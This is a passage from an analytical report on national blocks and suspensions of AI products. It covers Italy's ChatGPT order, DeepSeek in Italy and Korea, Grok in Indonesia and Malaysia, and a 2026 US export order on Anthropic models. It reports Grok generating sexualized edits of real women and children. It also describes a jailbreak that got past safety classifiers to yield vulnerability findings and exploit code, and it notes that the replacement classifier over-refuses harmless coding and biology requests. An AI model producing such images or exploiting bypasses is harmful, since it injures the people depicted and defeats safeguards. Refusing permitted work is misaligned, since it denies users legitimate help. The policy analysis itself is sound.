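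The Garante's president may act alone when a matter is too urgent to wait for its four-member board, but the order lapses unless the board ratifies it within about a month. The president signed the ChatGPT order ten days after the breach, and the board ratified it on 8 April. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, Carlo Blengino objected that the order gave no reason for the urgency. His complaint was fair, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug and the other problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. The Garante could have answered that 1.8 million Italians were using the service each month and that some of them were probably children.

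According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order gave OpenAI 20 days to reply, and the company blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

Blocking users in Italy did less than the order required, because the order covered the data of everyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose details OpenAI had collected from the web. The block kept OpenAI from gathering new conversations there, but the models still contained any information about people in Italy from their training data, and users in other countries could still ask ChatGPT about those people.

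### Nine conditions and a return in 29 days

OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April, and the earlier order would stop applying once it had. The other two were a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

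On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven conditions. ChatGPT returned that day (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023), a return interval of 29 days. The table compares the Garante's concerns with its demands and what OpenAI had done by that date.

| Concern | Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| The data breach | None | Had fixed the bug before the order |
| People not told how OpenAI used their data | Publish an explanation and show it before registration | Published one and linked to it from the registration page |
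| No legal basis for training | Rely on consent or "legitimate interest", and let people object | Chose legitimate interest and added objection forms |
| False statements about people | Correct them or, if that is impossible, delete the data | Offered deletion and said it was still researching correction |
| No age check | Ask users their age | Asked new users for a birth date and existing users to confirm their age |

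The conditions were unrelated to the event that prompted the inquiry, and they addressed the Garante's other concerns mostly by requiring OpenAI to give people information and forms. A child could get past the age check by typing a false birth date. OpenAI could not fully meet the third condition because it had no reliable way to correct a single fact inside a model. Italians did gain a practical way to object to the use of their data, through a form that OpenAI also offered to users elsewhere in Europe. That September, OpenAI also chose an outside company, Yoti, to verify the ages of Italian users with a selfie or an identity document.

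ChatGPT returned on the day OpenAI reported its compliance, so the Garante had little time to test the measures. California's DMV, by contrast, must find a company's evidence satisfactory before it lifts a restriction on robotaxis.

### The fine and the court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 revenue. Of this, €9 million was for the failings in transparency, legal basis and age checks before the block, and €320,000 was for failing to report the breach to the right authority. The remaining €5.68 million was for the publicity campaign, because OpenAI had placed newspaper notices and an interview with its chief technology officer without first getting the Garante's agreement on the content, which the order required. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

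The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 after OpenAI appealed. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* explains the reasoning. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. But its Irish subsidiary was recognised as its European base on 15 February 2024, and the court held that Italy should then have passed its unfinished case to Ireland. The Garante argued that this rule applied only to continuing violations, and that OpenAI's had ended in 2023. The court rejected that distinction because it would require judges to examine the violations before deciding which authority could investigate them.

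The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, and it did not rule against the 2023 block, which the Garante had imposed while it still had authority over OpenAI. The Garante has removed its decision to impose the fine from its website.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis, argues that the judgment leaves an enforcement gap when a company launches a product. A company could launch across Europe without an office there, break the rules, and then move any unfinished case to a country of its choice by opening an office in that country. The Irish authority could still pursue the old violations, but it would have to start years after they happened. The ruling also gives national authorities a reason to rely on emergency blocks, which take effect long before a company can change its regulator.

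### What the block did to Italian workers

Economists could measure the effects of Italy's ChatGPT block because neighboring countries kept access. The most dramatic result came from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They measured output by whether programmers published finished software releases, and reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. Releases happened on only 2.4% of days, however, and total activity did not change measurably.

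The same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on whether a user produced anything on a given day, though their estimate was consistent with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. Less experienced users seemed to produce slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the increase in acceptance remained significant, but the increase in output on the main measure did not.

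Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion. They studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, and measured how much each user contributed instead of whether the user was active. Contributions in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block and recovered afterwards. Contributions from the newest quarter of users fell most, by 15.2%.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week of the block, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The different measures and comparison countries probably matter too. Together, the two studies suggest that the block reduced programmers' work modestly at most, but they don't settle whether beginners gained or lost.

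Both studies probably understate the effect of losing ChatGPT, because some Italians evaded the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italian internet use would have been without the block. On the first working day of the block, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, a harder-to-detect way of hiding one's location, was about 9% higher over the week. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out the influence of VPNs by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had one, but the search data suggest that interest in VPNs was greatest then.

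*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. During the block, the analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts, and their forecasts became less accurate. An early version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), also reported that Italian companies more exposed to the technology underperformed others by about 9%. Four weeks without one chatbot could not plausibly have caused so large a loss, and other differences between the companies may explain much of it.

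These studies measured only the losses from the block. Nobody has estimated what Italians gained in privacy, so the figures cannot show whether the block was worthwhile.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek became one of the world's most downloaded apps in late January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and announced a block on 30 January, two days after sending its questions, in a press release that Chiara (2025) cites. No trigger interval can be given because there was no breach or accident to count from.

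OpenAI had negotiated a return in 29 days, whereas DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. The Garante announced no conditions for DeepSeek's return and no end date for the block. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the block. When a foreign company won't cooperate, a regulator depends on other businesses, such as app stores and internet providers, to enforce an order.

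South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek similar questions on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The commission recommended that the company stop offering the app while it made improvements. DeepSeek voluntarily paused new downloads on 15 February, 15 days after the commission's first questions.

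People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. The commission could only advise them not to enter personal information. Stopping downloads limits how many more people a service can harm, much as China's reported freeze on robotaxi licences kept fleets from growing, and it avoids suddenly cutting off existing users. But it doesn't protect people whose data the company is already collecting, and they were the ones affected by the problem the commission later found.

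In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, and the commission told it to have the copies destroyed. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. These remedies matched the harm better than Italy's conditions for ChatGPT, because the commission had examined where the data went before the app returned.

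### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or undressed. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It judged their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which made offenders easier to identify but did not stop the practice.

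Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. The blocks came about two weeks after the images began to spread widely, and eight days after Malaysia's first notice. Indonesia relied on a rule that online services must not help to spread prohibited content, so its authorities did not need to show that xAI had mishandled anyone's data or that its model was defective.

On 14 January X announced that it would stop its Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after 22 days, and warned that it could block Grok again if the violations continued.

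The change addressed the harm directly by restricting the function that people had abused. Its success depended on how well X's filters handled reworded requests, so a promise from the company was weak evidence that it worked. The two countries' blocks were also not solely responsible for the change. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and either was probably a greater threat to X's business than losing Grok's users in Malaysia.

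### Whether blocks achieve anything

The best argument for national blocks is that companies changed their products soon afterward. Within a month, OpenAI added privacy notices, objection forms and an age check, and extended some of these to users outside Italy. DeepSeek stopped sending Korean prompts to another company, and X restricted image editing. The regulators did not have to prove their cases in court first. Like the FDA's request that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, a block gives a company a commercial reason to settle quickly.

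Critics can point out that the blocks produced few lasting legal results. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine against OpenAI as the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over generative AI, and that fine no longer stands. Some of the changes were also superficial, and anyone with a VPN could get around the blocks.

How much evasion matters depends on who bears the harm. An Italian who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT mostly risked his own data, and a few such users did not weaken the Garante's bargaining position, because OpenAI still lost most of the Italian market. An Indonesian who used a VPN to reach Grok could still humiliate someone else, and a user in any country without a block could do the same to an Indonesian woman with only her photograph. For harms like these, a national block protects people mainly by pressing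 the company to change the product everywhere, and a country with a small market may not have enough influence to do that alone.

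## The United States order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone, three days after launching them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as the first US use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The department lifted the last of the controls 18 days after imposing them.

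### One model with two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Both attackers and defenders of computer systems can use that ability. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organizations for defensive use, through a program called Project Glasswing.

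Fable 5 was the public version. Anthropic added *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Users can sometimes get past such safeguards by wording a request in an unusual way, which is called a *jailbreak*. Anthropic did not expect to prevent every jailbreak, so it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. That way, a user who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. The worst case would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped to attack the safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

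Anthropic told the government several times about the planned launch and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But some officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

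### From launch to return

This timeline combines Anthropic's statements with the reporting by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan. Times are for the US East Coast.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. |
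| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the controls. |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide. |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington have ended without agreement. |
| 26 June | Lutnick clears Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. |
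| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public. |

The trigger interval was about a day, and the return interval for Fable 5 was 19 days. The warning interval has no clear starting point because officials' unease about Mythos grew over several weeks.

The shutdown was much broader than the order required. Export law does not treat US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, so Anthropic could legally have kept serving most people in the United States. But the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people sign up with an email address and can disguise their location with a VPN. OpenAI had complied with Italy's order by blocking access from Italy, which is easier than blocking by nationality, since a French engineer in San Francisco connects from the same city as her American colleagues. The order took effect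 immediately and carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic had little reason to experiment with partial access.

### Two accounts of a refusal

Anthropic and the administration agree that officials asked for action before Lutnick sent his letter and that Anthropic kept the models online. They disagree about how much warning the company had and how dangerous the bypass was.

The source at Anthropic told Axios that the 1 p.m. caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. An administration official said the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" and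 said a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

Anthropic could not realistically have fixed the model in 90 minutes, since it needed about two weeks to produce the remedy that the government accepted. It could have taken Fable 5 offline for a few days while it examined the evidence, but it thought the problem too minor to justify that. Sarepta also refused at first when the FDA asked it to stop shipping Elevidys, and gave in three days later, whereas Lutnick issued his order within hours.

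The bypass was a prompting method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It reported the exploit code in a fuller account on 30 June.

Anthropic maintained that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the findings.

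Sacks, by contrast, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that other models could give the answers Amazon obtained, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could have obtained from a harder target, where Fable 5 might succeed and the other models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Fable 5's special abilities, but its account describes no test on harder targets. Sacks needed the same kind of evidence to support his claim, and he supplied none in the posts that these articles quote.

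A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 users fewer safeguards because it wanted them to search for vulnerabilities. Concern about who those users were would explain the order better. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear how officials had learned of the suspected access. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

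### Who alerted the government

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and supplies it with computing power. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

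Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called officials that evening and the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a House committee a different account in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department.

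This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have told Lutnick that the model was dangerous without judging the safeguards weak, or it may have tested the safeguards only after the order. The government did not disclose the assessment when it issued the order, so either is possible.

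On 18 June four members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, who had tested the model, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access. In testimony, Kessler answered only some of the questions.

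### The "is informed" letter

Export controls usually work through published lists of goods and technologies that companies need a licence to send to certain countries. BIS can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The department keeps the letters private and often follows them with public rules.

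Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the two models, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions he relied on. One lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

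The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the first ground some factual basis. But a risk that Chinese military intelligence will misuse a model does not obviously justify an order broad enough to cut off a hospital in Britain. The government could reply that an intelligence service can pose as a customer in any country, though Lutnick did not make that argument in the letter.

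The order also went through little review. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that BIS did not need their approval for an "is informed" letter and had not held an interagency review. Just Security criticized the secrecy because it left the industry and the public unable to tell what the threat was or whether other models shared it. It added that the government might have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless it would consider broader safety rules for AI. The best defense of using export law is probably that it could stop a model within hours, when no law written for AI offered a clear way to do so.

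### Is using a model remotely an export?

Fable 5 users send text to a server and get text back, but the model never leaves the server, so it is disputed whether anything has been exported. The question also arises inside the United States because of the rule on *deemed exports*, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person in San Francisco, for example, as an export to that person's home country.

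Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

| Possible export | Argument for control | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that allow someone to run a copy | They are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them, so a control would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign staff |
| Dangerous answers | Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include tools for cyberattacks | Most answers have nothing to do with such items |
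| Any access to the running model | A foreign user gains the benefit of the technology | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

He called the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky". A ban on all foreign access made sense as a way to stop dangerous answers only if Anthropic's classifiers could not block them, which was in dispute. He also warned that a control on weights could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problem that worried the government.

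Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on the published text and is more skeptical. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves. He did not mention particular answers or name any controlled item that such answers could help someone build, so the argument about dangerous answers did not fit his order.

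The remaining issue was access. The essay notes that BIS said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it, and that the bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown adds that BIS took a similar view of remote software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website.

The Commerce Department would probably point to *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the replies. Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of doing this. If access lets a rival extract the technology, access might amount to a release. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and convert it to *object code*, which computers run. An expert can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the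 rules on deemed exports cover only source code, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make something a release before.

Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls. They argue that Congress would not need the bill if the department already had the power. This is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt rather than to create a new power.

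Under the existing rules, the critics have the better argument about ordinary users, but the government has a reasonable one about employees who handle the weights. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to consider the order.

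### The terms of return

Lutnick restored Mythos 5 first. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the licence requirement for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

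For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But if one attempt in 100 got through and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and it monitors use for patterns of abuse.

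The company also made four broader commitments:

- Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary testing standard for the industry.

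Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing, and it is unclear which parts the government required. Herrera and Nolan had reported in mid-June that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. If they were right, the government settled for much less, since the technical change blocked one known technique, which Anthropic had never considered dangerous. The promise of early access may matter more because it gives the government a better chance of finding the next bypass before the public can use the model.

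Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could have shortened the argument on 12 June if officials had accepted the company's scores or been able to check them.

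### Effects on users and other developers

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But Legion said the model was already "integral" to its platform, and a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Organizations that defend computer networks also lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Politicians in France and Britain concluded that their countries relied too much on technology that the US government could switch off.

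Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also describes complaints that the model refused basic biology questions, although the dispute had concerned hacking. Anthropic promised to reduce mistaken refusals. The harm from these refusals will be hard to measure because it consists of many small delays spread over many users.

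The order influenced companies other than Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, first to partners approved by the government (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for sharing models with the government before release and, according to the R Street Institute, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share models voluntarily, so developers that expect an export order if they decline have a strong reason to take part.

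### What each side did not know

The government had helped test Fable 5 before its launch and had not objected, but Amazon's researchers found a bypass within two days of release. Outside testers are valuable because they try things that the developer and the regulator have not thought of, and Amazon had the expertise to do this well. Its commercial ties to Anthropic gave it some reason to keep quiet, which makes its warning more credible.

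But the warning reached the government through a telephone call from a chief executive to a cabinet secretary. Officials had about a day to find out whether the bypass exposed abilities that other models lacked. Kessler's testimony suggests they relied on more than Jassy's account. If they compared Fable 5 with other models before acting, however, they did not tell Anthropic the results. Anthropic could run such comparisons itself, though it had an interest in the outcome. CAISI could have repeated them with a few days' notice.

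Anthropic also lacked information about the case against it, though it knew its model well. This was unusual for an operator facing suspension. Boeing and Cruise had known more than their regulators about the faults in their products. On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report which "we believe is the basis" of the order, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. If officials were mainly worried about Chinese access to Mythos, Anthropic spent that afternoon responding to the wrong concern.

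Secrecy also made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The export order was a separate decision by another department. The request to OpenAI and the fairly quick settlement suggest that officials had a real security concern. Without published reasons, neither that concern nor the earlier dispute can be ruled out as the motive.

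Officials may have had good reason to withhold some of the evidence, especially if it came from intelligence sources. The House members suggested a classified briefing for Congress, and officials could have offered a similar one to Anthropic staff with security clearances. A stop of a few days would have been defensible on Amazon's report alone, given how much damage a model with these abilities could do if its safeguards failed. It would have been easier to defend if officials had shown Anthropic the evidence at the start and told the company what would end the stop.

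## The cases compared: triggers, speed and information

The table lists the main cases by date. For Vioxx, the action listed is Merck's own withdrawal; for Davis-Besse, it is the shutdown that FirstEnergy negotiated; and for Elevidys, it is the FDA's request to stop shipments.

| Case | Trigger | Warning interval | Trigger interval | Return interval | Who held the decisive evidence | How the regulator got it | Scope |
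|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin, 1977 | Estimated deaths | Unclear | 2–3 months from the start of ordinary proceedings | None | Hospitals and researchers | Studies, foreign regulators, a petition | General sales, with exceptions |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Cracks at a similar plant | About a year | 197 days from the NRC's bulletin | 2 years | Nobody had seen the hole | Inspection after the shutdown | One reactor |
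| Vioxx, 2004 | APPROVe trial | 4½ years | 4 days | None | Merck | Merck told it | Whole product |
| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrian's death | Unclear | 8 days | None in Arizona | The crash was public | Public event | Tests in Arizona |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Second crash | 135 days | 3 days | 20 months to the end of the order | Investigators and Boeing | Boeing's call | Every MAX |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data breach | 10 days | 10 days | 29 days | OpenAI | Press reports | Data of everyone in Italy |
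| Makena, 2023 | Failed trial | Over 2½ years | 2½ years from the FDA's proposal | None | The maker | Trial required by the FDA | Brand and generics |
| Cruise, 2023 | Pedestrian dragged | 10 weeks | 22 days | None | Cruise | Another agency, then Cruise's video | Driverless cars in California |
| MAX 9 door plug, 2024 | Panel blew out | None known | 1 day | 20 days | Anyone could see the hole | Visible damage | 171 airplanes |
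| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Inadequate answers | None known | 2 days from the first questions | None announced | DeepSeek | Questions to the company | Whole service |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Privacy failings | None known | 15 days from the first questions | 72 days | DeepSeek | Questions to the company | New downloads |
| Elevidys, 2025 | Third death | 4 months | 15 days | 10 days, for patients who can walk | Sarepta | Sarepta's reports | All US shipments |
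| Ixchiq, 2025 | Accumulated reports | 129 days | No single starting point | None | Spread over many reports | Reports of side effects | US licence |
| Grok, 2026 | Sexualized images | About 2 weeks | About 2 weeks | 12 days in Malaysia, 22 in Indonesia | Anyone on X | Public posts | Whole chatbot |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | Over 100 cars stalled | None known | 1 day | About 4 months, in some districts | Baidu | Not published | Service in one city |
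| China's licence halt, 2026 | Same failure | None known | Up to 29 days | About 3 months | Baidu | Not published | New licences |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Bypassed safeguards | Unclear | 1 day | 14 days for Mythos 5, 19 for Fable 5 | Amazon | A call from Amazon; officials also cite their own evaluation | Foreign nationals by order, everyone in practice |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entered a closed freeway lane | 6–7 months | 6 days | Not over by early December | Waymo | Not published | Freeways in California |

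China's halt on new robotaxi licences ended in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). On 3 August 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that passengers could again hail Baidu's cars in three districts of Wuhan. The cars avoided the busy centre, and Baidu had still not published the cause of the failure or its remedy, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In April a city transport official had promised that the authorities would publish their findings.

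When a single event prompted the action, regulators or companies usually acted within a month. Most of the known warning intervals are much longer. Warning intervals measure hesitation better, because the trigger is by definition the event that finally led the regulator to act.

### Four explanations of speed

Regulators may act faster when harm is visible and easy to blame on the product. The FAA acted in a day after the door plug left a hole in an airplane. Vioxx, which caused heart attacks that looked like any others, stayed on sale for years.

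But visible deaths do not always lead to quick action. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) studied 95 drugs that regulators or companies had withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. Withdrawal took 13 years on average for drugs that killed through overdose, compared with four for drugs that killed at normal doses, even though an overdose is often easy to recognize as the cause of death. Regulators may have blamed the patient's misuse instead of the drug, much as Cruise's chief executive blamed a human driver.

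The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits this explanation worst. The government acted within a day, although no published account describes an attack that used the bypass.

Regulators might also act faster once others have. Malaysia blocked Grok a day after Indonesia did, and Norway and Canada had ended sales of phenformin before the United States suspended it. But regulators may be responding to the same events rather than to each other. They also often disagree. Onakpoya and colleagues found 16 drugs that stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. When Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone because of deaths from liver damage, the United States kept it on sale and required closer liver monitoring.

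Of these cases, the 737 MAX fits least well, because the FAA grounded it only after about 40 countries had barred it. The agency grounded the MAX 9 more quickly in 2024, before any foreign regulator had done so.

A regulator may also act sooner if it can stop part of a system instead of all of it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gave an example of a regulator without that power in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (2006), which called the FDA's punishments "brute, not nuanced". Drug companies had promised the agency 1,191 studies of drugs already on sale, and by September 2004 they had not started 68% of them. The FDA could not fine the companies. It could suspend a drug's approval, but that would have punished patients too, so the companies could safely ignore their promises.

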